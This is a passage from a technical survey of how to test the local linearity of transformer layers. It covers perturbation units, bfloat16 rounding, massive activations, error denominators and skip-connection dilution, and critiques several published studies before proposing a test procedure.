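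## Choosing the perturbation scale and the pass mark

After choosing a layer, a token and a direction, a tester must decide how far to move in that direction and how much error to accept. These choices can determine the result before the test is run. The same perturbation can look negligible or enormous depending on the unit, and the same error can look small or large depending on what the tester divides it by.

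### Units for the perturbation scale

Two perturbations show how much the unit matters. The first is random noise of length 3.2, which changes each of the 4,096 entries in the LLaMA2-7B example by about 0.05. The second, called the massive push below, has length 163. It moves the two massive dimensions away from zero by 141 and 83, the standard deviations Sun, Chen and colleagues measured for them.

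The table gives the size of both perturbations at a spike token and at an ordinary token of length 32. These sizes are based on the assumption that every ordinary entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the value for a median-sized entry. Two spike tokens are then typically 233 apart, and two ordinary tokens 27 apart.

| Unit | Noise, spike token | Noise, ordinary token | Massive push, spike token | Massive push, ordinary token |
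|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | 3.2 | 3.2 | 163 | 163 |
| Share of the full vector's length | 0.11% | 10% | 5.5% | 510% |
| Share of the ordinary part's length | 10% | 10% | 510% | 510% |
| Standard deviations per dimension | 0.17 in ordinary dimensions, under 0.001 in massive ones | 0.17 | 1 in each massive dimension | 470 and 277 |
| Share of the typical distance between two tokens of the same kind | 1.4% | 12% | 70% | 600% |

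Relative to the full vector's length, the same noise is 93 times smaller at the spike token than at the ordinary one. Adding noise equal to 1 per cent of the length of each token's vector therefore tests the two tokens under different conditions.

Scaling the perturbation in each dimension by that dimension's standard deviation suits both the very large entries and the ordinary ones, provided the tester computes the standard deviations over tokens of the same kind. But moving every ordinary dimension by one standard deviation at once is a large step. Its length is the typical distance from a token to the average of its group, which is 19, or 60 per cent of the length of the ordinary part.

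A standard deviation also measures how common a change is, which can differ from how much the change matters to the model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that eight directions held 95 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, yet keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. The model therefore depends on the other 760 directions, even though one standard deviation along any of them is a small change.

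No single unit works for every test, so the choice should follow from the purpose.

| Purpose | Unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing noise in the ordinary entries | Share of the ordinary part's length | The same noise has the same value at both kinds of token |
| Testing the massive activations | Standard deviations of each massive activation, over spike tokens only | A value of 1 is a typical natural change, and deletion is about 18 in LLaMA2-7B |
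| Predicting the effect of replacing one real activation with another | Share of the distance between the two | A value of 1 is the complete replacement |
| Predicting the effect of a steering push | Multiples of the planned push | The test then covers the size that the method uses |
| Isolating the error from normalization | Share of the full vector's length | For a perpendicular perturbation, RMSNorm's relative error depends only on this share |
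| Checking for rounding | Absolute change in each entry | The gap between neighbouring numbers depends on the entry's size |

Whichever unit a paper uses, it should also give the absolute length, so that a reader can convert to the others.

### Steps along changes that prompts produce

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured step size as a fraction of the distance between two real activations. They damaged prompts, for example by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, and checked whether language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters still answered correctly. At the last token, they moved the activation from the clean prompt 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way to the activation from the damaged prompt. They compared the resulting change in one output score with the change they predicted from the gradient.

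The prediction was close at a quarter of the distance, but the errors were already about twice as large for prompts the model got wrong as for prompts it got right. At the full distance they were about four times as large, and six to eight times as large in the final layer.

Garg and Beck attribute the growing gap to stronger curvature in the failed cases, but a longer displacement could also produce it. They argue that a longer displacement or a steeper slope would give the same ratio at every step. However, two purely quadratic errors also keep a constant ratio, whatever their curvatures, so terms above the second order must matter. If the error at distance s is s² + s³, for example, and the damage moves the activation twice as far in the failed cases, the ratio rises from 4.8 at a quarter of the way to 6 at the end. Comparing failed and successful prompts with displacements of equal length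 would separate the two explanations.

One of their diagnostics is useful for any sweep. They divided twice the error by the square of the step, which gives the same value at every step if the error is quadratic. If the value changes, second derivatives at the starting point can't predict the error. Each perturbation passed through all the remaining layers before it reached the output score, so the experiment didn't test a single layer.

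Patrawala and colleagues used a different unit because they wanted to know how a layer responds to the layer before it. They perturbed a layer's input by a multiple α of what the previous layer had added, with α running from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Across 46 randomly chosen Jacobians, the error was about 5 per cent for small α, which they judged low enough for their analysis. The smallest nonzero values of α were ±0.1, so the results don't show whether the error keeps shrinking as α approaches zero, as a Taylor remainder should.

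The same α can also change a spike token by very different amounts, depending on the layer. Just after the layer that creates the massive activations, α = −0.5 removes about half of each one, a change of 9 standard deviations in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, where the blocks add very little to those dimensions, α = −0.5 hardly changes them.

### The lower limit set by arithmetic

A computer stores each number with a fixed count of significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The format bfloat16 keeps 8 such digits, float16 keeps 11 and float32 keeps 24.

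| Format | Gap near 2,557 | Gap near 1,507 | Gap just above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 0.004 |
| float16 | 2 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| float32 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.00000006 |

In bfloat16, the massive activation of 2,557 rounds to 2,560. The next table shows the result of trying to shrink it by a small percentage.

| Intended shrinkage | Intended change | Change after rounding to bfloat16 |
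|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7.7 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 12.8 | 16 |
| 1% | 25.6 | 32 |
| 5% | 128 | 128 |

With a 0.3 per cent perturbation, the layer receives the same massive activation as before, so a tester who doesn't check the stored input would conclude that the layer is insensitive to that activation. At 0.5 and 1 per cent, the stored change is 25 per cent larger than intended, so even a perfectly linear layer would appear to have a 25 per cent error. To avoid both problems, the tester can store the perturbed vector first, subtract the original from the stored version, and use that difference as δ in the linear prediction.

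Rounding also affects the output. A block in the middle layers might add between 2.6 and 26 to a massive activation of 2,557, but a bfloat16 stream can hold only multiples of 16 at that size. Subtracting the layer's input from its output therefore gives 0, 16 or 32, whatever the block produced. One can avoid this error by recording the block's output before the skip connection adds it to the stream.

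The float16 format has smaller gaps between representable numbers but cannot hold numbers above 65,504, so the value of 696,320 that Chen, Tian and colleagues found in Gemma3-27B-it would overflow to infinity.

A reader can sometimes infer the format from published values. The value above and the 43,008 that the same census found in gpt-oss-20b are multiples of 4,096 and 256 respectively, the gaps between adjacent bfloat16 numbers at those sizes, so the measurements probably used bfloat16. The largest value that Sun, Chen and colleagues reported for LLaMA2-7B, 2,622, is not a multiple of 16, the bfloat16 gap at that size, so it probably came from a finer format.

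Even in 32-bit precision, a perturbation can be too small. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, perturbed the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B and divided the change in the final vector by the size of the step. At a step of 0.1 in Llama, directions with larger singular values generally produced larger responses, as the Jacobian predicts. At a step of 10⁻¹⁰, leading and trailing singular vectors, single coordinates and a random direction all gave similar results.

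Most of the smallest steps changed nothing. A few pushed a number to the next value the format can hold, and dividing the resulting jump by a tiny step gave an enormous slope. In the sweeps, the median slope was exactly zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Neither estimates the derivative, although the median alone would suggest a constant function and the mean a very unstable one. A single layer has fewer operations in which a rounding error can grow, so its smallest usable step may be smaller, but the tester has to measure it.

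### When the response is close to zero

Rounding can hide a layer's response, and it can also make an unresponsive layer look nonlinear when the test uses relative error. If a tester scales up a spike token's whole vector, RMSNorm cancels the change, so the attention block's predicted and true responses are both zero apart from rounding. The relative error is then one rounding error divided by another, which can be any number.

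Dividing the error by the predicted change can also mislead, though less obviously, when the response is small but real. Suppose that a typical perturbation changes the block's output by a vector of length 1. In one direction, the Jacobian predicts a change of 0.0005 and the true change is 0.001. The error is 100 per cent of the prediction but only 0.05 per cent of a typical response. For such directions, dividing the error by the typical response at the same scale, for the same kind of token, gives a more sensible figure.

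The denominator of the relative error also matters when the response is large. When a tester deletes both massive activations in the example, the error in the normalized ordinary part is 91 times the predicted change but only 99 per cent of the true change. Dividing by the true change makes a severe underestimate look moderate, while dividing by the predicted change does the same for a severe overestimate. A paper that gives a percentage error has to state which denominator it used.

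### Size ratio, mean cosine and departure scale

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) developed a method that avoids some of these problems and applied it to image encoders, which turn an image into a vector. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, had earlier plotted an image classifier's deviation from its linear prediction against distance. They set no tolerance, so their curves did not give a distance at which the prediction fails.

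Let Φ be the encoder, x an image, J the Jacobian at x, u a direction of length 1 and η the perturbation scale. The response is

Δ(η, u) = Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x)

and the linear model predicts ηJu. The size ratio compares the squared lengths of the two, averaged over the test directions:

S(η) = [mean of ‖Δ(η, u)‖² / η²] / [mean of ‖Ju‖²]

The mean cosine compares their directions:

C(η) = mean of [Δ(η, u) · Ju / (‖Δ(η, u)‖ ‖Ju‖)]

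S(η) and C(η) are both close to 1 when η is small enough. For a tolerance τ, the departure scale is the smallest η at which S(η) leaves the range from 1 − τ to 1/(1 − τ), or C(η) falls below 1 − τ. Under this range for S, a response that is too large by some factor counts the same as one that is too small by that factor.

Szymkowiak and colleagues tested seven trained encoders on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 2,048 random directions per image and 17 scales, each about 1.78 times the one before. They measured scales in gray levels, where one gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the usual 0 to 255 pixel range.

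With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the median departure scale ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. For every encoder except DINOv2, the median was smaller than the error of about 0.29 gray levels from rounding an image to whole gray levels. With a tolerance of 50 per cent, the medians ranged from 0.17 to 1.23.

The linear model failed at smaller perturbations along the Jacobian's leading singular vector than along random directions. In four encoders, the median scale at which it failed along that vector was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest scale tested. In the other three, the median was 4 to 12 times smaller than for random directions.

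The way the response failed also depended on the direction of the perturbation. Along the leading singular vector, the response was too small from the start. Along random directions, the median size ratio first rose to a peak between 1.3 and 8, then fell below 1 only at 4 to 20 gray levels. Comparing only lengths at the scale where the ratio crossed 1 would show perfect agreement, even though the response had by then turned far away from its predicted direction. A test needs both a sweep over scales and a measure of direction to catch this.

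The size criterion is stricter than the cosine criterion. Because S uses squared lengths, a tolerance of 10 per cent lets the response be only about 5 per cent too long or too short. A cosine of 0.9 allows it to point 26 degrees away from the prediction, which, for a response of the right length, is an error of 45 per cent of the prediction's length. To keep that error below 10 per cent, the cosine must be at least 0.995. A tester who needs the whole predicted vector to be accurate should therefore report the relative error, ‖Δ − ηJu‖ / ‖ηJu‖, alongside the size ratio and mean cosine.

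Szymkowiak and colleagues also estimated how much rounding contributed. The rounding error in Δ does not shrink with η, so its contribution to the squared response per unit scale grows as 1/η². They fitted the measurements at the three smallest scales to a constant plus a 1/η² term, and excluded any scale where that term made up at least 5 per cent of the measured value. They checked the procedure on artificial encoders with known answers. They measured no departure from linearity in a linear encoder, and their results for two nonlinear encoders were within 2 per cent of the correct values.

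#### What carries over to a language-model layer

The definitions apply to a transformer layer once the tester replaces Δ with the block response and J with the Jacobian of the blocks alone, but the numerical values used for images do not. All pixel values share one fixed range, so a gray level means the same thing in every input dimension, and the residual stream has no equivalent unit. Random directions, a reasonable default for pixels, are also a poor default at a spike token.

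The departure scales also describe whole encoders, from the pixels to the final vector. A single layer could follow its linear prediction over a longer range, because fewer nonlinear steps contribute to the error. How much longer is hard to predict from depth alone. In image networks with 8 to 218 layers, Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the departure scale was inversely proportional to depth before training but hardly depended on depth afterwards. They left other kinds of model to future work.

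### The size ratio when massive activations shrink

The example of the shrinking massive activations gives an exact answer against which to check the method. When both shrink by a fraction t, the normalized ordinary part grows by about t/(1 − t) of its length, while the linear model predicts t. The size ratio is the square of the quotient:

S(t) = 1 / (1 − t)²

With a tolerance of 10 per cent, S(t) reaches its limit of 1/0.9 at t = 0.051. The linear model therefore fails when the largest activation has fallen by 131, or 0.93 of its natural standard deviation. The mean cosine doesn't detect this failure, because the ordinary part gets longer without turning. The earlier departure scale of 9 per cent, for the same layer, came from a 10 per cent tolerance for the error in length, so the size ratio is nearly twice as strict at the same nominal tolerance.

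Szymkowiak and colleagues tested each random direction together with its opposite. This is sensible for random directions, because the leading error in the squared length changes sign with the direction and so cancels exactly within each pair. Here the opposite of shrinking the massive activations is enlarging them, and the average of the two is

S(t) = ½ [1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 + t)²]

The average reaches the limit only at t = 0.187, a change of 478, or 3.4 standard deviations. At that point the response to shrinking is 23 per cent longer than predicted and the response to enlarging is 16 per cent shorter. Averaging more than triples the departure scale and hides the asymmetry, which matters because deletion shrinks the activation. When Szymkowiak and colleagues tested the steps of DeepFool, an attack that changes an image until a classifier gives a different label, they used only the sign that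 the attack uses. A tester should likewise keep the two signs separate for any intervention that goes in only one direction.

### How the skip connection flatters a test

Suppose the block response is a tenth as long as the layer's total change, which also includes the perturbation δ. The table shows errors in the block response divided by the length of the total change.

| Error as a share of the block response | Error as a share of the total change | Share of the total squared length |
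|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

The last row describes a model that leaves out the blocks and predicts that the layer passes δ on unchanged. It only just meets a tolerance of 10 per cent. If the block response is perpendicular to δ, the cosine between the predicted and true changes is 0.995.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, where they fitted one linear map per layer to the vectors of many tokens instead of computing a Jacobian. The score was 1 minus the share of squared length that the map left unexplained, and it was around 0.99 for models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT. The scores fell significantly when they removed what the skip connection carries, and they attributed the high scores partly to the small size of the blocks' output. If a block's output were a tenth as long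 as the stream, a map that copied the stream unchanged would score about 0.99.

The blocks look much less linear when they are fitted alone. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports that the best linear map left 61 per cent of the variance unexplained in one Llama feed-forward block and over 70 per cent in the most nonlinear GPT-2 blocks.

A test of how the response grows with the perturbation has the same weakness. Jaca and colleagues sent finite perturbations through complete layers, including skip connections, and plotted the size of the resulting change against that of the perturbation. The slope on logarithmic axes was 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the perturbation almost exactly doubled the change, which they interpret as a linear response. But the skip connection alone would give a slope of exactly 1. The blocks clearly contributed something, because the perturbations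 grew rapidly in the first few layers. Even so, the slope describes only the size of the change and would not reveal a shift in its direction.

The dilution is most severe for massive activations. Shrinking both massive activations by one standard deviation sends a change of length 163 through the skip connection, but changes the attention block's normalized input by only about 0.04. The block would have to amplify that change about 400 times for its response to reach a tenth of the total change.

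### Setting the tolerance before the sweep

The tolerance should depend on what the linear model is for. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured two published methods at the step sizes they use. One of them, ODIN, detects images unlike the training data, and moves each image slightly along the sign of a gradient before scoring it. Its step was longer than the departure scale in at least 93 per cent of images for every model tested. The score still changed in the predicted direction at least 97.8 per cent of the time, but by a median of only 31 to 64 per cent of the predicted amount. The linear model is therefore good enough for a method that needs only the sign of the change, but not for one that needs its size.

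DeepFool depends more on the size. If the classifier followed its linear prediction, DeepFool's first step would change the label of every image. The first step changed between 8.5 and 39.4 per cent of the labels, depending on the model. DeepFool still succeeded by taking further steps and repeating the linearization after each one, so a method's success does not show that the linear prediction it uses is accurate.

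Choosing the tolerance after seeing the results allows very different conclusions from the same data. In the shrinking example, the error reaches 5 per cent of the prediction at 0.9 standard deviations, 10 per cent at 1.6 and 50 per cent at 6. With a 5 per cent tolerance, the layer counts as linear only within its most common variation, but with a 50 per cent tolerance it counts as linear far beyond that. Predicting that the blocks do not respond at all provides a fixed baseline, because the error is then exactly 100 per cent of the true response. A linear model with a larger error is worse than ignoring the blocks.

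### A procedure for the test

1. **Set the precision.** Run the model in float32. If it doesn't fit in memory, record the layer's input and run that layer alone in float32, with the full text as context. Repeat an unperturbed run to see how much the output varies without any change.
2. **Choose the unit.** Measure the mean and standard deviation of each massive activation over spike tokens, and the length of the ordinary part for each group of tokens. Choose a unit that fits the purpose, and record the absolute length as well.
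3. **Fix the pass mark.** Before the sweep, write down the tolerance, what the error will be divided by, the range of scales that matters and the share of inputs that must stay within the tolerance.
4. **Check the code on known functions.** A linear map should never depart. RMSNorm with shrinking massive activations, on the LLaMA2-7B example, should depart at 5.1 per cent by the size ratio and 9.1 per cent by the relative error, both with a tolerance of 10 per cent.
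5. **Sweep the scale.** Use about four scales for every factor of ten, from just above the rounding limit to the largest change that the intended use involves. For the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, ten scales cover the range from 0.1 standard deviations to deletion. Test the two signs separately.
6. **Measure the block response on its own.** Add the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks before they enter the stream, and subtract the same sum from the unperturbed run. Compare the result with Jδ − δ, using the δ that the computer actually stored.
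7. **Handle very small responses.** Exclude scales where rounding contributes more than a few per cent of the response. Where the Jacobian predicts almost no change, divide the error by the typical response for that kind of token.
8. **Find the departure scale for each input.** Take the first scale outside the tolerance and interpolate between it and the one before. If an input fails at the smallest scale, report that scale as an upper bound. If it never fails, report the largest scale tested as a lower bound.
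9. **Report the distribution.** For each group of tokens, give the median, the quartiles, the worst 5 per cent and the share of inputs that fail at the scale of interest. A mean alone can hide rare failures such as those Razzhigaev and colleagues found in OPT-1.3B, where the errors of some layers had a long tail.

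## What published tests of layer linearity show

Several papers from 2026 report that transformer layers respond almost linearly over some range. The four most relevant used different models, tokens and error measures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Only Patrawala and colleagues compared a single layer's response with the response predicted from its own Jacobian, and their check probably left out the token where massive activations most often occur.

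### A layer's response and its own Jacobian

Patrawala and colleagues studied how a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. They counted a correction whenever two adjacent layers' contributions at a token had a cosine similarity of −0.1 or lower. In Llama 3.1 8B, most tokens had roughly 8 to 12 corrections among the 31 pairs of adjacent layers.

They ran their check of 46 Jacobians, described earlier, to make sure that the Jacobians represented these layers well. With a for the previous layer's contribution, c for the tested layer's own contribution and J for the Jacobian of c, the error was

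error = ‖c(h + αa) − c(h) − αJa‖ / ‖c(h + αa) − c(h)‖

This design is good because it leaves out the skip connection, compares whole vectors, and uses a direction that occurs in real texts. The 5 per cent error for small α is relative to the true response. The paper calls the approximation good up to α = 0.5 but gives no error for the larger steps. If the remainder were purely quadratic, an error of 5 per cent at α = 0.1 would grow to roughly 25 per cent at α = 0.5.

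All 46 Jacobians came from pairs of layers in which one corrected the other. Llama's start token had no corrections in any of 100 texts, so this sample can't include it. The first token can't attend to later ones, so its vectors are the same in every text. The 100 texts therefore amount to a single observation, but the result holds for any text that begins with that token. A small doubt remains because the counts come from the instruction-tuned model, while the check may have used the base model.

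The start token may have no corrections because a correction is defined only between adjacent layers. The layers that create and cancel the massive activations are far apart, so the definition excludes what is probably the largest reversal at that token.

Random sampling would probably have missed the start token too. The texts used for the counts averaged about 790 tokens, so 46 random tokens from them would include a start token only about 6 per cent of the time. Testing spike tokens therefore requires selecting them deliberately.

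#### A cosine that levels off

Patrawala and colleagues also found that the cosine between a and the layer's contribution changed almost linearly as α went from −1 to 1. When they raised α above 2, the correction began to weaken, and they suggested that the mechanism saturates.

A perfectly linear layer could produce the same curve, because a cosine depends on the length of the whole contribution. Suppose a has length 1 and the layer normally contributes −0.2 along a and 0.98 in a perpendicular direction. Each unit of α adds another −0.3 along a and 1.5 in a third direction.

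| α | Contribution along a | Length of the contribution | Cosine with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 1.28 | −0.27 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 3.26 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −1.40 | 6.24 | −0.22 |

The contribution along *a* grows at a constant rate, but its cosine with *a* peaks and then falls. To test for saturation, one would plot the contribution along *a* instead of the cosine.

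### Similar Jacobians at different inputs

Skifstad and colleagues wanted to compute one set of Jacobians in advance and reuse it for every prompt, so they asked how much a layer's Jacobian changes from input to input. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they took 50 Jacobians at the last token of different prompts and scored every pair:

sim(W, X) = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ (U_X Σ_X)‖₊ / (‖Σ_W‖ ‖Σ_X‖)

For each matrix, U contains the top m left singular vectors, which are the output directions with the largest responses, and Σ contains their singular values. The numerator is the sum of the product's singular values, and the denominator uses root-sum-of-squares norms. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

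Scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in middle layers, where prompts on a single topic scored around 0.5. Skifstad and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. They concluded that the layers are locally linear.

However, similar Jacobians at two inputs don't guarantee that a linear model accurately predicts the change between them. The function x + sin x has a slope of 2 at both x = 0 and x = 2π. A linear model at zero predicts a rise of 12.6 between these points, but the function rises by only 6.3. The exact change between two inputs is the average Jacobian along the straight line between them, multiplied by the step.

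Two matrices with a score of 0.8 can also differ greatly. The score is never lower than the ordinary cosine between them when each is restricted to its m leading directions and treated as a long list of numbers. The restricted matrices therefore differ by at least 60 per cent of either one's size at a score of 0.8, and by at least 87 per cent at 0.5.

The score also does not depend on the input directions. Suppose two Jacobians have the same singular value and the same output direction u, but one responds only to changes along v₁ and the other only to changes along a perpendicular direction v₂. Their score is 1, yet for a perturbation along v₁, the first predicts a response and the second predicts none. A better comparison for steering would apply both Jacobians to the planned perturbation and compare the results.

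The steering method takes each Jacobian at the average activation of many prompts, which adds another source of error. The average of a set of vectors is shorter than their average length unless they all point the same way. In the earlier example of an ordinary token, the average has length 25.6 instead of 32, so RMSNorm scales a perpendicular perturbation by about 25 per cent more at the average than at a typical token.

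#### Could outlier dimensions raise the score?

Outlier dimensions may account for much of the similarity. If a layer responds strongly in the same few output dimensions at every input, the leading left singular vectors will always point towards those dimensions. The score weights directions by their singular values, so one shared direction can dominate it.

For example, suppose two Jacobians each have ten leading directions. They share one, which has a singular value of 6 in both. The other nine have singular values of 1 and are perpendicular to those of the other matrix. The score is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8, although only one of the ten directions matches.

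Skifstad and colleagues found that a few singular values dominated each Jacobian, as this hypothesis predicts. Gemma 2 also normalizes each block's output, and a large learned gain in that step could strengthen the same output dimensions at every input. Their baseline of random orthogonal matrices doesn't rule this out, because those matrices have no dominant direction to share.

To control for the outlier dimensions, a tester would delete them from the outputs of both Jacobians and recompute the score. For comparison, the tester would delete the same number of randomly chosen dimensions instead. If only deleting the outlier dimensions lowers the score substantially, they account for much of the similarity.

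#### Could the activation norm shrink the errors?

Skifstad and colleagues also measured how closely a steered model followed a planned sequence of activations. They estimated the size of the Taylor remainder from sampled runs, used the largest estimate to compute a bound on the tracking error, and found that the error stayed below the bound in ten runs. This result does not show that the remainder is small, because a large remainder gives a looser bound.

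The controller also corrects errors while it runs, so it can track well even with a poor linear model. On unusual prompts, such as Japanese text and attempts to elicit harmful output, the linearization error grew but tracking remained stable.

They divided the tracking error by the average size of the layer's activations. A second hypothesis is that very large values inflate this average and make the errors look small. If one token in 100 were a spike token of length 2,968 and the others had length 32, the average length would be 61 instead of 32, which would reduce every relative error by almost half.

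The average probably covers only last tokens, since the method models only those, and few of them are spike tokens. Outlier dimensions could still make the error look small. If one of them makes up 0.9 of a vector's length, an error as long as the rest of the vector is only 44 per cent of the full length. Dividing the remainder by the true block response, with and without the outlier dimensions, would test for this. It would also remove the dilution from the skip connection.

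The main model, Gemma-2-2B, is a weak case for studying massive activations. In the census by Chen, Tian and colleagues, its largest value was only about 59 times the median at the same token.

### Linearity of an output score

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested the whole path from one vector to the model's prediction. They gave a GPT-2 model a list of countries and capitals that ended with an unfinished sentence about Spain. They then changed the last token's vector after layer 7 and measured y, the model's score for "Madrid" minus its score for "London". For a step of size ε along a chosen direction, the nonlinearity was

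|Δy(ε) − ε y′(0)| / |ε y′(0)|

The ratio stayed mostly below 0.2 over the plotted range, except at very small steps, where the denominator is close to zero. The paper estimated the slope y′(0) from a fit to small steps instead of computing the derivative, so this test shows whether the response is straight but can't detect an error in the Jacobian. The paper gave ε as an absolute amount rather than relative to the activation's size, which makes the result hard to compare with others.

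A separate experiment used the true gradient to predict changes at many layers and tokens. The predictions generally agreed with the measured changes, but one of the individual sweeps shown deviated strongly from linearity, so the result from layer 7 is not representative of every site.

Their most realistic test used 20 pairs of prompts that differed only in the country. In GPT-2 small, they moved the last token's vector after layer 10 in steps along the difference between the two prompts' activations. The median relative error remained small over the range of steps they tried. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0 here, so the change passed through only layer 11 and the final normalization. This is close to a single-layer test, but the skip connection also carries the change directly to the output, which could make the score look linear even if the layer's own response was nonlinear.

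A score can also hide errors that a vector comparison would catch. If the layer's response is wrong in a direction that affects "Madrid" and "London" equally, the difference between their scores doesn't change.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) perturbs the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and tests whether a linear estimate correctly predicts the change in the top-ranked next token. This criterion is still more lenient, because getting the top token right requires less accuracy than predicting a layer's output vector. The estimate reproduced 89.7 per cent of these changes at the perturbation scale used in the paper's experiments, and agreement fell at larger scales.

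#### Adding two perturbations

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also tested whether the effect of two perturbations applied together equals the sum of their separate effects, as it must in a linear system. They divided the difference by the sum of the separate effects' sizes, and this error was also mostly below 0.2.

An additivity test would be useful at spike tokens because it doesn't require a Jacobian. In the LLaMA2-7B example, deleting both massive activations together changes the normalized ordinary part far more than the two separate deletions combined. By the same measure, the error is about 80, or 400 times the reference level of 0.2.

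### Linear maps fitted to similar tokens

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, tested layer linearity without computing Jacobians. For each token, Yoo found the 64 other tokens whose vectors pointed in the most similar directions, and fitted a linear map from their vectors before a layer to their vectors after it. Yoo then used the map to predict the original token's vector after the layer. The study covered DistilGPT2, four Pythia transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models, which have no attention.

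Yoo grouped the results into three error regimes and compared the linear maps with small neural networks fitted to the same data. Yoo measured each error as a share of the layer's whole output vector, including the part the skip connection carries.

| Regime | Linear map | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.43 |

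The overall error of 41 per cent doesn't measure nonlinearity alone. Neither the linear maps nor the neural networks receive the other tokens' vectors, so neither can reproduce what attention takes from them. Yoo likewise says that the error may come from interactions between tokens as well as from nonlinearity. If nonlinearity were the main cause, one would expect the neural networks to do much better than the linear maps, but they did slightly worse overall.

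The fitting method is another likely cause. Yoo's main linear maps keep at most 64 directions, while even the smallest model's vectors have 512 dimensions. The skip connection alone passes on all 512, so a map limited to 64 directions cannot fully reproduce it.

This limit can produce a large error even for a layer that returns its input unchanged. If ordinary tokens vary independently, as in the LLaMA2-7B example, and a tester fits the map to 64 of them chosen at random, the error for such a layer would be about 0.6. Real nearest neighbours have more in common with the token, which would reduce the error by an unknown amount.

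A useful baseline would predict that every layer leaves its input unchanged. Where a layer's contribution is a tenth as long as the resulting vector, this baseline has an error of 0.1, lower than the 0.18 that the fitted maps had in the best regime. A fitted map is informative about the layer only if it beats this baseline.

Yoo tested whether the fitted errors were related to the model's behaviour by replacing a layer's output with the map's prediction and measuring the change in the next-token probabilities. In the low-error regime, larger errors generally went with larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but in the high-error regime the correlation was only 0.06.

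#### What happened to the first tokens

Yoo sampled eight random positions from each text of up to 192 tokens, so the study probably included first tokens, unlike most such studies. The 2,000 texts used for fitting would have supplied about 80 first tokens per layer, or 0.5% of the sample.

In models with massive activations, spike tokens could have produced very small errors even if the layer's response to a perturbation was not linear. Spike tokens point in nearly the same direction, so most of a spike token's 64 nearest neighbours would also be spike tokens. In the middle layers, the skip connection carries their vectors forward almost unchanged, so a linear map fitted to them would predict the layer's output almost perfectly. The small errors would then show only that the layer adds little to a spike token.

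In the layer that creates the massive activations, the error could instead be very large, because the vectors don't yet share a direction and their neighbours may be ordinary tokens. Yoo didn't report errors by position. A breakdown by layer and position would show whether either effect occurred.

### How the test designs compare

The table summarizes each study's main test.

| | Patrawala and colleagues | Skifstad and colleagues | Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez | Yoo |
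|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 | Seven models with up to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Tokens | Those where one layer corrects another | Last | Last | Random positions |
| Directions | The previous layer's contribution | None, because it compares Jacobians | Two directions and their sum | None, because it fits maps to data |
| Scale | Up to half of that contribution | Differences between prompts | Absolute step size | 64 nearest neighbours |
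| What the test measures | Error in the layer's response | Similarity of output directions | Nonlinearity of a score | Error in the next vector |
| Divided by | True block response | Sizes of the two Jacobians | Predicted change in the score | Length of the next vector |
| Skip connection | Left out | Included | Included | Included |
| Result | About 5% for small steps | Up to about 0.8 | Mostly below 20% | 18% to 62% |

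Patrawala and colleagues provide the best evidence that a layer can be close to linear at ordinary tokens, but their result covers only small steps in one kind of direction, in layers that correct the previous layer. The other three studies support weaker conclusions about a layer's own response, because none compares that response with the layer's Jacobian. None of the four studies reports separate results for spike tokens.

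### Why testers choose the last token

Two of the four studies used the last token for their main tests. So did Garg and Beck in their study of damaged prompts, and Janiak and colleagues in their study of paths between activations. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026), which studies GPT-2 models with local Jacobians, also uses the last token, and Fernando and Guitchounts computed their Jacobians at that token. The last token is rarely a spike token. An exception is a short LLaMA2-7B prompt that ends with its first period, which is a spike token in that model.

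Using the last token makes sense because the model predicts the next token from that token's vector. Many steering methods also change only that vector, so their linear models need to be accurate only there. Skifstad and colleagues point out that choosing other positions to steer is largely guesswork, because there are so many possible combinations and the best choice depends on the model.

With the full text as context, a last-token test also covers part of the influence of massive activations, because it includes changes in how much the last token attends to spike tokens. It does not cover the effects of changing the spike tokens themselves.

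Some steering methods add the same vector at every token, including the first. In the middle layers, this may matter little, because the added vector is tiny compared with a spike token's vector. The risk is greater in the layer that creates the massive activations, because the first token doesn't have them yet and the added vector can change how large they become.

A last-token result is therefore good support for steering at the last token, but it doesn't justify a general claim that a layer is locally linear or a prediction about editing massive activations.

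### The missing test of massive activations

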